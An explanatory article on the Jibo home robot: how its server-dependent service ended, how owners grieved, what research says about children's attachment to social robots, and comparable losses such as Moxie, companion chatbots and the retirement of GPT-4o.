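# Jibo owners' attachment and grief when their robot was to be shut down

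## What Jibo was and how its service ended

Jibo was a talking tabletop robot for the home. An American start-up of the same name delivered the first units in September 2017, and much of what the robot did depended on the company's servers. The company closed in late 2018. In March 2019, some of the robots told their owners that the servers would soon be shut down. Owners said they were sad and worried, and described the shutdown as the coming loss of a family member. Their reactions raise the question of what a company owes people who buy a companion from it when the service ends. Most of the evidence about these owners comes from journalists' interviews with a few willing owners and from comments owners left online.

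### The robot and its maker

Jibo was a social robot, built to interact with people through speech, gaze, movement and displays of emotion. Its inventor, Cynthia Breazeal, had worked on such robots since her student days at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she built an early one called Kismet (Fortune, 2014). She later founded MIT's Personal Robots Group, and Jibo was her first commercial product. It stood about 11 inches tall and had no arms, legs or wheels. A screen served as its face, usually showing a single white eye, and three motorised joints let it swivel, lean and tilt its head. Using cameras and microphones, it could detect a person entering the room, turn towards them and greet them by name.

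The company opened a crowdfunding campaign on Indiegogo in 2014 and raised more than $3 million. It also raised about $70 million in venture capital; *Social robot maker Jibo sells off assets* (Crowe, 2018) puts the sum at nearly $73 million. After long delays, the first robots reached customers in September 2017, and the public could order one a month later for $899. By then Amazon and Google were already selling smart speakers that did more for a fraction of the price.

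The Verge's *They welcomed a robot into their family, now they're mourning its death* (June 2019) reports that around 6,000 units were ordered in Jibo's crowdfunding presale, while WIRED's *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart* (March 2019) reports that more than 7,000 people funded the robot. The figures may count different things, since backers did not have to order a robot. Neither figure shows how many robots were in homes by 2019, because the company had cancelled its overseas orders in 2016 and buyers still waiting for a robot could get a refund.

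### What needed the servers

Jibo needed its maker's remote servers for some of its functions. The company had at first planned for the robot to rely on them less. In 2015 it licensed on-device speech software from a firm called Sensory. Opus Research's *Jibo is First Licensee of Sensory's Cloud Free Natural Language Software* (2015) reported that Breazeal welcomed strong performance without needing an internet connection. Sensory published a statement describing a Jibo that could process all of its users' speech internally.

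The robot that reached customers worked differently. Its intelligence "resides in the cloud", according to SlashGear's *Jibo Review*, written around the launch. *The Interaction Flow Editor* (Huggins, Ostrowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that Jibo used Google's cloud service to turn speech into text and its own engine to turn text into speech. The paper concerns robots in research use, but Breazeal and two of her co-authors had worked at the company.

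Jibo therefore needed an internet connection to answer an ordinary question. When an owner said "Hey Jibo" and asked about the weather, for instance, the robot sent the sound over the home's Wi-Fi to a remote service, which returned a transcript. Software matched the transcript to a known kind of request and fetched the answer from an online source, and the robot spoke it, usually with some movement. If any step failed, the owner got a slow answer or none. News, commute times and radio also needed outside data. In *Failed Robot Toy Jibo Tells Users Goodbye*, Gizmodo expected a shutdown to affect the camera too, because photographs went to the cloud through Jibo's phone app.

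Movement depended much less on the servers. SlashGear pointed out that the dances were preset motor patterns, and Gizmodo described a video in which a Jibo told its owner that most of its menu buttons should keep working. On 12 March 2019, one owner commented under Crowe's article that speech recognition had stopped on a newly updated robot, but that the robot still called its owner by name and danced on command. This is only one comment, but it suggests that Jibo could recognise familiar people and obey a few fixed commands without the servers.

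In later research with Jibo, too, the robot's body could carry out the commands it received, but most of the conversation came from outside it. *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), which tested a system for small talk, used the robot's onboard capabilities for gaze, pose and movement and added a compact PC. In *A HeARTfelt Robot* (2024), where children discussed artworks with a Jibo, a separate computer sent the robot its commands and the language model GPT-4 wrote many of its replies. End of service, when a maker or its successor stops running the servers a product needs, would therefore leave owners with a robot that could look around and dance but could hardly talk with them.

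### Decay before any shutdown

Owners began to lose functions before anyone announced that the service would end. In late November 2018, an anonymous source told Crowe that thousands of Jibos were still working "with full services". On 8 December, an owner of two robots wrote in a comment under the article that both had stopped working after a change to the home network. On 3 January, another owner commented that their robot could not play the news that day.

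The fullest account is the WIRED essay, by a reviewer who had kept a Jibo on a kitchen counter for more than a year. By March 2019 the robot was taking longer and longer to answer simple questions, and on some days it didn't deliver the news. It had not given commute times for at least a month. It also started word games when nobody was in front of it, and more than once it hung limp with a blank screen, then recovered hours later. The reviewer called this "digital dementia" and attributed it to malfunctioning servers that nobody was repairing. That explanation fits the slow answers and the missing news and commute reports, which depended on the servers. The limpness and the unprompted games could equally have come from a fault in one ageing robot.

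Jibo's support pages also went offline in early 2019. Gizmodo found that the support site's security certificate, which the operator must renew periodically, had lapsed 31 days earlier, and that emails to the company's contact addresses bounced. According to the WIRED reviewer, the company never wrote to customers to say that it was closing or how long their robots would work. The last email the reviewer could find, from 19 July 2018, advertised a discount.

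### The farewell message

Former employees prepared Jibo's farewell long before owners heard it. In the summer of 2018, after the company had laid off most of its staff, dozens of them returned to its Boston offices for a long weekend to decide how the robot should say goodbye. Xconomy's *Jibo's Last Dance, and the Social Robot's Hope for the Afterlife* tells the story mainly through Rich Sadowsky, Jibo's former head of security and privacy.

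The volunteers considered moving the robot's character to owners' phones, but this was too much work for a group with few resources. They also considered releasing the code so that owners could run the robots themselves, which Sadowsky opposed on security grounds. They settled on a short farewell speech with music and a dance. This was practical because the instructions were simple enough to store in the robot's own memory, so a robot that had received them could perform the farewell even if the servers were off. Developers wrote the code, writers and voice artists worked on the speech, and animators made the dance. The volunteers then held the finished command, waiting for word that the servers would be shut down.

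In the speech, Jibo told owners that the servers "are going to be turned off soon", without giving a date, and that their interactions with it would then be limited. It referred them to Jibo's website for more information, but the site was by then mostly broken, as The Verge observed on 4 March 2019 in *Dying social robot Jibo goes out with a song and a dance*. Jibo thanked owners for having it around and asked that someday, when everyone had far more advanced robots at home, they tell theirs that Jibo said hello. It then tilted back its head, swayed and spun through a full circle.

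The update reached robots around the start of March 2019. On at least some of them, it added a "Goodbye" menu item that played the farewell when pressed. It also switched off the blue ring of light that had shown when the robot was listening. The WIRED reviewer, an owner who spoke to The Verge, and a reader who commented under Hackaday's *Uncertain Future of Orphaned Jibo Robots Presents Opportunities* (2019) all noticed the missing ring. The Hackaday reader had several updated robots and reported that they all worked fine otherwise, whereas the owner who wrote on 12 March called an updated robot "barely functional". Perhaps the servers were failing intermittently.

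According to Sadowsky, the update carrying the message had been going out for only a short time when word came that the decision to shut off the servers was not final. The update was withdrawn before the remaining robots received it. He thought hundreds might already have had it, though this is one former employee's rough estimate. His account explains why only some robots said goodbye. If thousands were in use, most owners learned of the coming shutdown from the news or from other owners.

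### Who held the servers, and until when

The message followed a change of ownership. In June 2018 the investment firm SQN Venture Partners registered a security interest in Jibo's property, which gives a lender the right to take the property if the borrower fails to pay. A former Jibo executive told Crowe that SQN, the lender, then acquired the company's assets. The sale became public in November 2018. The Robot Report, a trade publication, later dated the purchase to June, but that was when SQN registered the security interest. SQN kept the servers running and did not answer reporters' questions.

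Before it closed, the company also granted Breazeal's group at MIT a licence to keep working with the robots, with Jibo's source code on MIT's own servers. Jibo's former chief executive confirmed this to Xconomy. The licence covered only educational projects. Sadowsky hoped it might one day extend to owners who volunteered for research, but in 2019 it did not cover them.

Many accounts nonetheless date the end of the service to March 2019. Hackaday wrote that month as though the servers had already been shut down. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020), a research paper on voice assistants, states that Jibo's creators turned off the online services in March and that the robot danced once more "before falling silent forever". Both mistook the announcement of the shutdown for the shutdown itself. In June 2019, nearly three months after the message, The Verge found the robot more or less unchanged.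 In March 2020 an owner commented on Crowe's article that a Jibo at home still worked, though it had less to say, and had giggled the week before. In July 2020 The Verge reported in *Jibo, the social robot that was supposed to die* that most functions remained. Kenneth Williams, an owner from its earlier story, was still consulting his robot every day. These reports come from a few attached owners and cannot show that every robot worked, but they are enough to show that the servers were still running.

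NTT Disruption, a subsidiary of the Japanese telecommunications group NTT, bought Jibo's assets, including three patents, in 2020, and owners learned of the purchase that May. The company wanted the robot for hospitals and schools. Its president, Marc Alba, told The Verge that Jibo would remain operational for people who had already bought one. Members of an owners' group on Facebook were relieved by the news.

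The promise held for three years at most. In *Jibo is dead (again)*, a blog post from January 2024, the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck wrote that NTT Disruption had closed in 2023 "and with it Jibo". He gave no month and did not describe what happened to the robots in people's homes. A reader asked beneath the post whether someone would take over the server, which suggests that the service had stopped by then. The date when owners' robots lost the service is not established. It was certainly after July 2020, which was more than a year after the farewell message, and most probably in 2023.

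### Jibo in 2026

MIT's robots outlasted both the company that made them and NTT Disruption, presumably because the licence had let the university run them from its own servers. Its researchers have used Jibo steadily. *A Robotic Positive Psychology Coach to Improve College Students' Wellbeing* (2020) describes a portable station that combined the robot with a tablet and an extra camera, for use where students lived. MIT Media Lab's *Jibo Community Social Robot Research Platform @Scale* (2024) announced a plan to make Jibo a research platform by lending robots to researchers elsewhere for up to eight weeks. At an MIT Media Lab workshop on 22 July 2026, participants reported on several weeks of living with a Jibo and built new interactions for it with large language models. The programme is for researchers and does not restore the service that owners had paid for.

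The company Lingverse has used Jibo's name to market another product, iKairos, which WIRED reported on in the summer of 2026. iKairos is a small camera device that a person can wear or mount at home, and it turns moments of the day into AI-generated images for a journal. Lingverse says it is carrying forward Jibo's original dream with the blessing of Jibo's founding team. Its chief executive, Jiawei Gu, once sat on Jibo's board but was not one of its founders. Lingverse lists Jibo as a product on its website, although it does not own the robot's intellectual property rights. It says it holds several of the core patents but declines to name them. Marty (2026), in *iKairos is an AI wearable with a physical camera cover*, reported from the IFA electronics fair in Berlin that the device had attracted $29 million in funding. At the time of WIRED's report, iKairos was not yet on sale, and Lingverse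 planned to take advance orders later in the year.

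## How owners became attached and what they felt

Some owners came to treat Jibo as a member of the household, although cheaper smart speakers did more. They liked its manner more than its usefulness, much as Breazeal had intended. She told the American Psychological Association in 2018 that a social robot should feel like "a someone rather than a something". Darden School of Business' *Rise of social robots* reports her view that designers should start from how people interact with one another.

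### What drew owners in

Owners who spoke to The Verge liked the way the robot noticed them, and for many it had become like a dog that meets them at the door. Whenever Kenneth Williams entered the room, his Jibo turned its head to say hello or make a joke. Sammy Stuard kept his in the kitchen, where it greeted everyone who walked by. When he left in the morning, he would kiss his wife goodbye and then tell the robot to have a good day, and it would wish him the same or remind him to take his wallet.

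The same attentiveness made some people feel guilty. Joe Nusbaum felt "a twinge" when he left for work because the robot would sit alone all day, though he knew this made no sense. He switched it off before long absences.

Jibo also started conversations, which the smart speakers of the time did not do. Jeffrey Van Camp, who wrote the WIRED essay *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*, worked from home and found it pleasant to have someone ask how he was while he made lunch. Jibo reminded other owners not to work too hard. But Christal White's Jibo sometimes interrupted her conference calls.

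The robot remembered people's birthdays, and several owners bought it a cake for its own, which they celebrated on the anniversary of the day they first plugged it in. The cakes are weaker evidence of affection than they seem, because Williams, who also bought one, said he only wanted an excuse to eat cake.

Jibo had touch sensors in its body and cooed when someone stroked it. Van Camp mentions this in passing, and the other owners say less about it than about the greetings, so touch may have contributed little to their attachment.

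Owners had much more to say about Jibo's character, which included a liking for penguins, macaroni and the film *Wall-E*, and a terror of water. Van Camp called the robot "he" because it described itself as a boy robot. Members of the owners' Facebook group showed one another the penguin trinkets they had placed beside their robots.

In WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; 'simulated love is never love'*, Julie Carpenter, who studies how people deal with new technologies, said that when something moves around us with apparent purpose, we credit it with goals or awareness, even if we know it has little autonomy. Jonathan Gratch of the University of Southern California added that once people feel a thing has emotions, they also feel it deserves protection from harm. That would account for Nusbaum's guilt.

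Jibo's physical body probably contributed to owners' attachment. *Designing social robots for older adults* cites a six-week home study from 2008 in which Kidd and Breazeal tested a weight-management coach. Participants reported more trust in the coach and a stronger emotional bond with it when it was a physical robot than when it was a computer version. In Electronic Design's *If we can be emotionally attached to lamps*, Breazeal described people putting hats on Autom, an earlier robot coach.

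Owners could become attached to Jibo without believing that it cared about them. Researchers often call such one-sided bonds parasocial. Van Camp knew that his Jibo was not sentient. The owner who wrote *When your robot breaks your heart* (Science Borealis, 1 April 2019) knew that the robot's personality was programming and projection, and did not get sentimental about technology, but had still grown fond of it.

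Breazeal's group studied how a robot should talk to win children's trust. According to The Verge, the group found that children say more about themselves if the robot asks "What about you?" It also found that children may think the robot has broken if it falls silent after they answer, so the robot should fill the pause with a sound such as "hmm".

Kory Westlund, Park and colleagues used the same question with Tega, a fluffy storytelling robot from Breazeal's lab, in *Measuring Young Children's Long-Term Relationships with Social Robots* (2018). Tega said that it was afraid of messing up and had once forgotten the words of a song. After a pause, it asked what the child was not so good at. Friends confide in each other, so the researchers treated the amount a child disclosed as one measure of closeness. Jibo asked its owners about their day, but it is unclear whether it used these techniques.

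### What owners said about losing it

Most of these owners spoke while their robots still at least partly worked. They were reacting to the farewell message, or to news of it, and to the decay some had already noticed.

Williams, aged 44 and living in New York, gave one of the milder accounts. He had just lost his job when he plugged Jibo in on 1 November 2017, and he talked to it every day for the year he was out of work. It sat on his bedroom desk, where it gave him the weather and his calendar, and he played its games. He owned two other companion robots, an Anki Vector and a Sony Aibo, but had opened neither. News of the shutdown took him aback, but he told The Verge, "I didn't cry or anything". He remarked that people expect the things they buy to last forever.

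Stuard, a grandfather in Tennessee, bought his Jibo through the crowdfunding campaign because robots intrigued him. He moved his Alexa speaker to a holiday home to give Jibo the central place. His three grandchildren loved it more than he or his wife did, and the youngest, at 16 months, called it "Bo". His eight-year-old granddaughter, Maddy, chatted with it for hours. After the update she asked why its blue ring no longer lit up, and he explained about servers and a company in financial trouble. He compared her reaction to that of a child learning that a family pet is going to disappear. He said she was "a little devastated" but did not break down.

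Later that day Maddy handed him a note for Jibo's maker. She wrote that if she had enough money, "you and your company would be saved", and she thanked Jibo for being her friend. She also asked whether the family would put the robot in a box and bury it. Stuard thought he would keep it on a shelf as a memento of his first robot. Apart from the note, this account of Maddy's feelings comes from her grandfather, who was fond of the robot himself and proud to be the grandparent who had one.

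The farewell message gave no date for the shutdown, and Nusbaum found the uncertainty hardest. He compared it to having someone very sick in the house and not knowing whether they would die soon or recover, or whether it was a false alarm.

White, a 42-year-old marketing and customer service director in Bedford, Texas, was already tired of her Jibo. Her children played word games with it, but she and her husband had talked about moving it to an empty guest bedroom. Then the robot announced that its servers would shut down. "My heart broke," she told WHYY. She compared the robot to a husband's annoying dog that you discover you loved all along. Her account is useful because she had no long devotion to the robot to justify. News of a loss may also create some of the affection that owners then remember having felt before.

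Van Camp's account was the most painful of the named ones. He had helped care for his mother through dementia a few years earlier, and he recognised the pattern when Jibo forgot tasks and talked to the wall. He wrote that he felt crushed to know that anything the robot said might be its last words. He and his wife gave it more attention in those months, and she took it to her office, where colleagues had been wanting to meet it. He thought he owed it "a little hospice". He suggested that his mother's illness might have made it easier for him to care about the robot, so his grief may have been as much about her illness as about Jibo.

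Science Borealis collected stronger statements from elsewhere. Tom Guarriello, a podcaster, said that he and Karen had played the farewell message together, and that she wept while he felt a lump in his throat. One parent was making sure a daughter spent extra time with the robot so that she would not regret leaving things unsaid. Another owner, unnamed, wrote on social media that the family was "literally suffering from depression", though nothing suggests a diagnosis. The Science Borealis writer, who expected the robot to die that day, was sad but composed. The writer took comfort in having had a place in the early history of personal robots, and noted that the robot had said good morning as usual.

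### How typical these owners were

Journalists sought out owners who were upset about the shutdown. The Verge's reporter talked with owners by phone and in the Facebook group, and everyone she spoke to loved the robot's personality. Vice's *This $899 IoT Robot Will Soon Brick Itself* (2019) took its account of the farewell from a video posted in the same group. Owners who had put their Jibo in a cupboard after a month were unlikely to join a group of enthusiasts, and reporters writing about mourning had little reason to look for them.

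The group had more than 600 members in June 2019 and about 700 a year later, or roughly one member for every ten robots ordered in the presale. The comparison is loose because some backers took refunds, the company sold more robots later, and one household could supply several members. Membership also does not prove attachment, since people used the group to solve technical problems too. Nobody surveyed owners at large, so the share who felt anything like grief is unknown.

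Some owners seem to have been less attached. The Verge reported in 2020 that some devoted owners had bought extra second-hand Jibos, which went on sale online after the farewell, so other people must have been selling them. Van Camp recalled that many early buyers were angry because the robot arrived with only a small part of what the company had promised, at 18 times the price of some smart speakers. Joanna Stern, who reviewed it for The Wall Street Journal, called it "intriguing, creepy, and annoying" and told readers not to buy one.

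People who did not own a Jibo responded with a mix of sympathy and ridicule. Gizmodo called the robot a failed toy and found its farewell "strangely sentimental". Readers of the community site MetaFilter discussed the story under the title *I want to say I've really enjoyed our time together* (October 2019). One said they knew what it was like to let a robot into their daily habits and have a company kill it, and that they missed Google Reader, a discontinued program for following websites. Others imagined a toaster's last words. A harsher commenter called Breazeal's technology underwhelming but "ruthlessly exploitative".

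A parent in the same discussion was relieved never to have heard of Jibo until then. Their youngest child, who was on the autism spectrum, formed relationships with even rudimentary AI, and the parent dreaded having to explain a death that a company had caused because it was not making enough money. Most of these commenters had no Jibo, so their comments are not good evidence of what owners felt, but they show how people might have reacted to an owner who admitted to mourning.

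### Whether children can discount a pretend friend

Sherry Turkle had raised the parent's worry before any shutdown. Turkle studies people's relations with technology at MIT and is a friend and colleague of Breazeal. In *Why These Friendly Robots Can't Be Good Friends to our Kids* (2017), an article for The Washington Post that Valley News also ran, she discussed a claim on Jibo's website that the robot's relationships were the most important thing to him. She argued that adults can "wink" at this because they know they are playing a game, but children may believe it.

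Her evidence came from a 2001 study she ran with Breazeal, the roboticist Brian Scassellati and Olivia Dasté. They introduced 60 children aged 8 to 13 to two early social robots, Kismet and Cog. The children thought the robots were alive enough to care about them, and still believed this even when the roboticists explained how the machines worked. One eight-year-old decided that a broken Kismet was sleeping with its eyes open, as his father did. Another concluded that Kismet had stopped talking to him because it preferred his brothers.

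Turkle thinks social robots differ from dolls, although roboticists sometimes reply that children have always befriended dolls. A girl who has broken her mother's crystal can work through her guilt by putting her dolls in detention, because a doll takes whatever role she gives it. A social robot makes demands and says it has feelings, so the child tries to work out what it wants and provide it. Turkle fears that children who learn friendship from such a partner will mistake a tidy imitation for real friendship and be slower to develop empathy. She had already raised the question of authenticity in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007), and in Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) she extended her warning to chatbots sold as companions for the lonely.

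According to Turkle, Breazeal answers that people already have relationships with adults, children, animals and machines, that they are good at telling these apart, and that robots will be one more kind. Jacqueline Kory Westlund, then a doctoral student in Breazeal's group, developed the point in MIT Media Lab's *Making new (robot) friends*. She wrote that people love pets, cars and fictional characters without being loved back in a human way, and that nobody expects a dog to replace a child's friends. It seemed to her that children place robots somewhere between a person and a computer. She thought they might know a robot is pretending and happily suspend disbelief.

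Her group's own results make that last suggestion doubtful. In the Tega study, 44 children aged four to seven met the robot seven times over about two months. Interviewers asked whether the robot would be sad if it had no friends, and scored a yes as 2 and a no as 0. The average was 1.73 after the first session and 1.71 after the last, so the belief barely changed as the children got to know the robot. The children also tended to say that Tega really liked them and was not just pretending.

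In an earlier report on the same children, *Measuring Children's Long-Term Relationships with Social Robots*, they showed how close they felt to someone by choosing among seven pairs of circles, from barely to heavily overlapping. After one session the robot averaged 4.54, compared with 4.71 for a best friend and 1.88 for a film villain. So Turkle seems right that many young children do not discount the friendship. Neither study followed children long enough to test whether the friendship harmed their empathy, the most important part of her argument.

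Maddy does not fit neatly on either side, because she understood that a company had made Jibo and that money might save it, but still thanked it as a friend. She is only one child, and she was older than all the children who met Tega.

Scassellati's later work suggests that time with a robot can help some children deal with people. In *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018) placed an early Jibo prototype in the homes of 12 children with autism spectrum disorder, aged 6 to 12, for 30 days. Each day the child, a caregiver and the robot played games for up to half an hour about emotions, other people's perspectives and putting things in order. The robot made eye contact with the child, then looked towards the screen or the caregiver to draw the child's attention there.

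The main measure was joint attention, the ability to follow and share another person's focus. A researcher tested it during play, with the robot absent. Nine children had usable scores, and the averages ran as follows:

| When tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot came | 16.89 |
| First day with the robot | 15.67 |
| Last day with the robot | 20.89 |
| 30 days after it left | 18.22 |

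The children's scores rose by a statistically significant amount during the month with the robot. A month later, they had lost about half of the gain, and their scores no longer differed significantly from those on the first day. Caregivers also reported that the children made more eye contact with them and with other people. In Disability Scoop's *'Social Robots' Show Promise As Autism Intervention* (2018), Scassellati said the improvement was more than the team had hoped for.

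The study used the month before the robot arrived as each child's comparison and had no separate control group. It could not separate the robot's effect from the effects of the games or of spending half an hour a day with an attentive adult. Other studies of robots and autism have had mixed results. *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions*, a review of randomised trials, describes one in which children improved more at recognising emotions when a robot called NAO joined their group therapy than when it did not. *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot* cites a study in which a robot encouraged children to ask questions, but no more than a human alone did.

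Even a firmer result would answer only part of Turkle's objection. Scassellati's robot kept steering the child towards a caregiver who sat alongside, and it was limited to one session a day, whereas Maddy could talk to hers for hours about anything. The families also gave the robot back after a month. When the researchers returned 30 days later, they tested the children's joint attention but not whether the children missed the robot.

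## What research on lost robots and chatbots adds

No researcher seems to have followed Jibo's owners through the loss of their robots. The closest studies are of what people post when a robot or chatbot is being shut down, along with a few experiments and surveys. Many people describe such losses in similar words, which makes the Jibo owners' accounts more believable, but hardly anyone has measured how deep the grief goes or how long it lasts.

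### Tweets about the end of Jibo

*Death of a Robot* (Carter, Reig and colleagues, 2020) compared tweets about ten losses. Three involved robots: Jibo; Kuri, another home robot, which its maker discontinued in July 2018; and Opportunity, a NASA Mars rover whose mission ended in February 2019. The others were the deaths of three celebrities and three famous animals, and the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. The researchers collected tweets from the week after the news of each loss, excluding retweets and replies.

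The researchers took 100 tweets on each subject (only 42 on Kuri were usable) and removed names, jobs, skills and other clues. Then they paid 354 people in the United States and Canada to read 27 tweets each and choose whether each was about a human, an animal, a robot, an object or something else. Participants chose "human" 74% of the time, although only 32% of the tweets were about people. The researchers also searched a larger set of tweets for "R.I.P." or "rest in peace".

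| Subject of the tweets | Answers of "human" | Tweets with "R.I.P." |
|---|---|---|
| Three celebrities | 92–96% | 51–72% |
| Three animals | 76–85% | 52–56% |
| Opportunity | 63% | 9% |
| Notre-Dame | 54% | 0.4% |
| Jibo | 45% | 5% |
| Kuri | 38% | 4% |

These figures do not show that people grieved for Jibo as they would for a person. Readers mistook tweets about a burning cathedral for tweets about a human more often than they mistook tweets about Jibo. After the researchers removed the details, a sentence of thanks and farewell could fit almost any loss, and readers tended to guess "human" whatever the subject. People seldom used wording more specific to death, such as "R.I.P.", for robots.

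Opportunity also had no social abilities, and hardly anyone had dealt with it in person, yet people wrote about it in more human terms than they did about Jibo. Of the tweets about the rover that contained the word "you", 73% were addressed to the rover itself, compared with 8 of 36 (22%) for Jibo. Nearly half of the pronouns in the Jibo tweets were "it". Carter and colleagues suggest that the rover's fame explains the difference.

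The larger set contained only 192 tweets about Jibo, and the researchers thought that most of the people who wrote them probably knew a good deal about robots. Nobody checked how many of them owned a Jibo. The study is therefore better evidence of how interested onlookers reacted to the news than of what happened in owners' homes.

### Death words after two minutes

People can describe a robot's shutdown as a death even when they haven't had time to grow fond of the robot. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to sort screws while a faceless industrial robot arm leaned in and seemed to watch. After about two minutes, a researcher asked each student to switch the arm off, supposedly to stop it overheating. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they do when most robots shut down. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the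 motors stopped.

In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 20 students who saw the arm stop suddenly described it negatively, mostly with words about death, such as "dying" or "lifeless". Only three of the 20 who saw the arm fold up spoke negatively, and most of the rest said it had gone to sleep or back to its resting place. The group that saw it fold up also rated the arm as more likeable, intelligent and alive than the other group did.

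The students spoke immediately after the event and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, as Oberlender and Erel acknowledge. Even so, their answers suggest that talking about a robot's death is not strong evidence of attachment to it. Owners' actions are better evidence, such as talking to Jibo every day for a year or giving it extra attention for months while it failed. The experiment may also apply to Jibo's farewell dance, since a gentle ending can be easier to watch but can also make a machine seem more alive just as it stops.

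### Children and Moxie

Moxie is the clearest case of children losing a social robot. Embodied designed the small blue robot, which had a large animated face, to teach social and emotional skills to children, particularly autistic children. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing after a funder withdrew. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* reported that the $799 robot would stop working as a result. According to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*, some parents offered to pay much higher subscription fees than Embodied had ever considered.

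Parents also filmed their children's reactions. CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* describes a video in which a father tells his daughter that the company has run out of money. He says somebody may buy it, but for now she should play with Moxie as much as she can. The girl then sits with the robot on the living-room floor. Her father was honest about the cause and gave her some hope, much as Maddy's grandfather did when he explained Jibo's servers.

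Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, used videos of this kind to study how adults judge such a loss. They searched social media and got 280 results, of which 11 were distinct videos about the shutdown. They chose four clips of distressed children, combined them into a four-minute film and showed it to 72 adults in the United States. The adults then wrote about who was responsible for the children's suffering and whether the service should have continued.

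Participants blamed the company most often, but also blamed parents, developers, marketers and government. Some thought the company should have managed its money better, and others thought the robot should have worked without its servers. Similar numbers of participants supported and opposed requiring such a service to continue after a company closes. Some opponents worried that children would become unhealthily dependent on it.

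The researchers did not study any children, and they chose clips that showed distress. They found that adults who watch such distress take it seriously, but they could not tell from their survey how many Moxie owners' children were upset or for how long. In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at the families' experience by analysing the company's public messages and users' reactions online. They concluded that Embodied had left parents to deal with the emotional and technical consequences.

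Losing a robot could be worse for some autistic children. In heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*, Marion Kern warned that any break in habit puts autistic people under great stress and can lead them to withdraw further, so a replacement robot would not solve the problem. This is an expert's expectation, not a finding about Moxie's users. Sara Harrison's report for MIT Technology Review, which Longreads (2026) recommended, also lists the sudden "death" of a robot friend among the risks of using robots as therapy for autistic children.

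### When a chatbot ends

Studies of chatbots examine the people who suffered the loss more directly. Jaime Banks (2024), in *Deletion, departure, death*, questioned 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app, in the days before and after its developer closed it in 2023. Most described the loss as a death, either literally or as a metaphor. Many had worked out with the chatbot what to do about the shutdown, and most coped by saving its persona to recreate it on another service.

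Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports that one user, Mike, told Banks he felt he was losing the love of his life and hoped that his chatbot, Anne, could come back. An article from Syracuse University, where Banks works, says that a few respondents were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. Reactions among Jibo's owners varied in a similar way, although answers from 58 people who chose to respond cannot show how common either reaction was.

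A much larger collection of posts helps explain the spread. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) gathered 307,717 usable posts from five Reddit communities about chatbots. A language model flagged 86,551 of them (28%) as being about the end of a relationship with a chatbot, whether the company or the user had ended it. The researchers read a random sample of 500 posts themselves and found that only 10% qualified, so many of the flagged posts were probably false alarms. Their findings rest on about 800 posts that they analysed by hand.

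Users reacted very differently to similar events, depending on how they understood them. Those who gave the chatbot a name and called it a partner or family member tended to write about heartbreak, while those who treated it as a tool complained about poor service. Users who thought the change was reversible often kept trying to undo it. One described an endless cycle of restoring old conversations, watching the persona fail and losing it again. Users who had chosen to end the relationship seemed to move on more easily.

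Users who called the loss a "death" did not always think it was final. One person reported partly "reincarnating" a companion on Google's Gemini. The posts are public and mostly in English. They were written at a single moment, so they cannot show how any one user felt a few months later.

### Three kinds of grief

Writers on these losses borrow several ideas from research on human grief, including anticipatory grief, which is felt before an expected loss. The idea fits Jibo's owners well, because those who spoke to reporters in 2019 were still living with their robots. But people who expect a loss usually have some idea when it will come, and Jibo's owners had none. Their wait lasted more than a year, and most probably about four. The interviews record how owners felt during the wait, but it is unknown whether they mourned again when the service stopped or had lost interest by then.

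The psychologist Pauline Boss developed the idea of ambiguous loss, in which the one mourned is neither fully present nor fully gone. Poonsiriwong and colleagues use it to explain why some chatbot users cannot stop trying to repair a changed companion. The idea fits Jibo even better, because the robot stayed on the kitchen counter and could still turn its head and dance while its answers slowed and its news reports disappeared. Jeffrey Van Camp described this kind of loss when he compared Jibo's decline to his mother's dementia.

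In Jibo's case, though, much of the ambiguity was avoidable. Doctors often cannot tell a family how an illness will go, but whoever controlled the servers could have told owners which functions would stop and when. A clear notice would have spared Joe Nusbaum some of the uncertainty he found hardest, though owners would still have been sad.

Disenfranchised grief, a term from the grief researcher Kenneth Doka, is grief that other people do not recognise as legitimate. The term fits Jibo owners only partly. Strangers online joked about the robot's end, and some owners, including Nusbaum, seemed embarrassed by their feelings. But owners also had a Facebook group of people who felt the same way, and reporters listened to them sympathetically. There is no sign that family or friends refused anyone comfort.

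The risk may be greater for people without such a group. Banks warned in the Syracuse University article that people who lose an AI companion may grieve deeply without support if others do not take the loss seriously. Customs can also help. Carter and colleagues mention a Japanese repair business that offered Buddhist funeral rites for Aibo robot dogs it could not mend, which gave owners a recognised way to say goodbye.

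### The removal of GPT-4o

A similar conflict arose in August 2025 over GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI had released in May 2024 and made the default in ChatGPT. On 7 August the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

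*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some users described full grief, and one regretted not getting to say goodbye. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai cautions that people write such posts for an audience and may heighten their grief for effect.

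Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, up to the end of March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the disputed GPT-4o, to sort them into categories. About 40% of the posts that could be analysed gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Among these, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. A post could count under two reasons.

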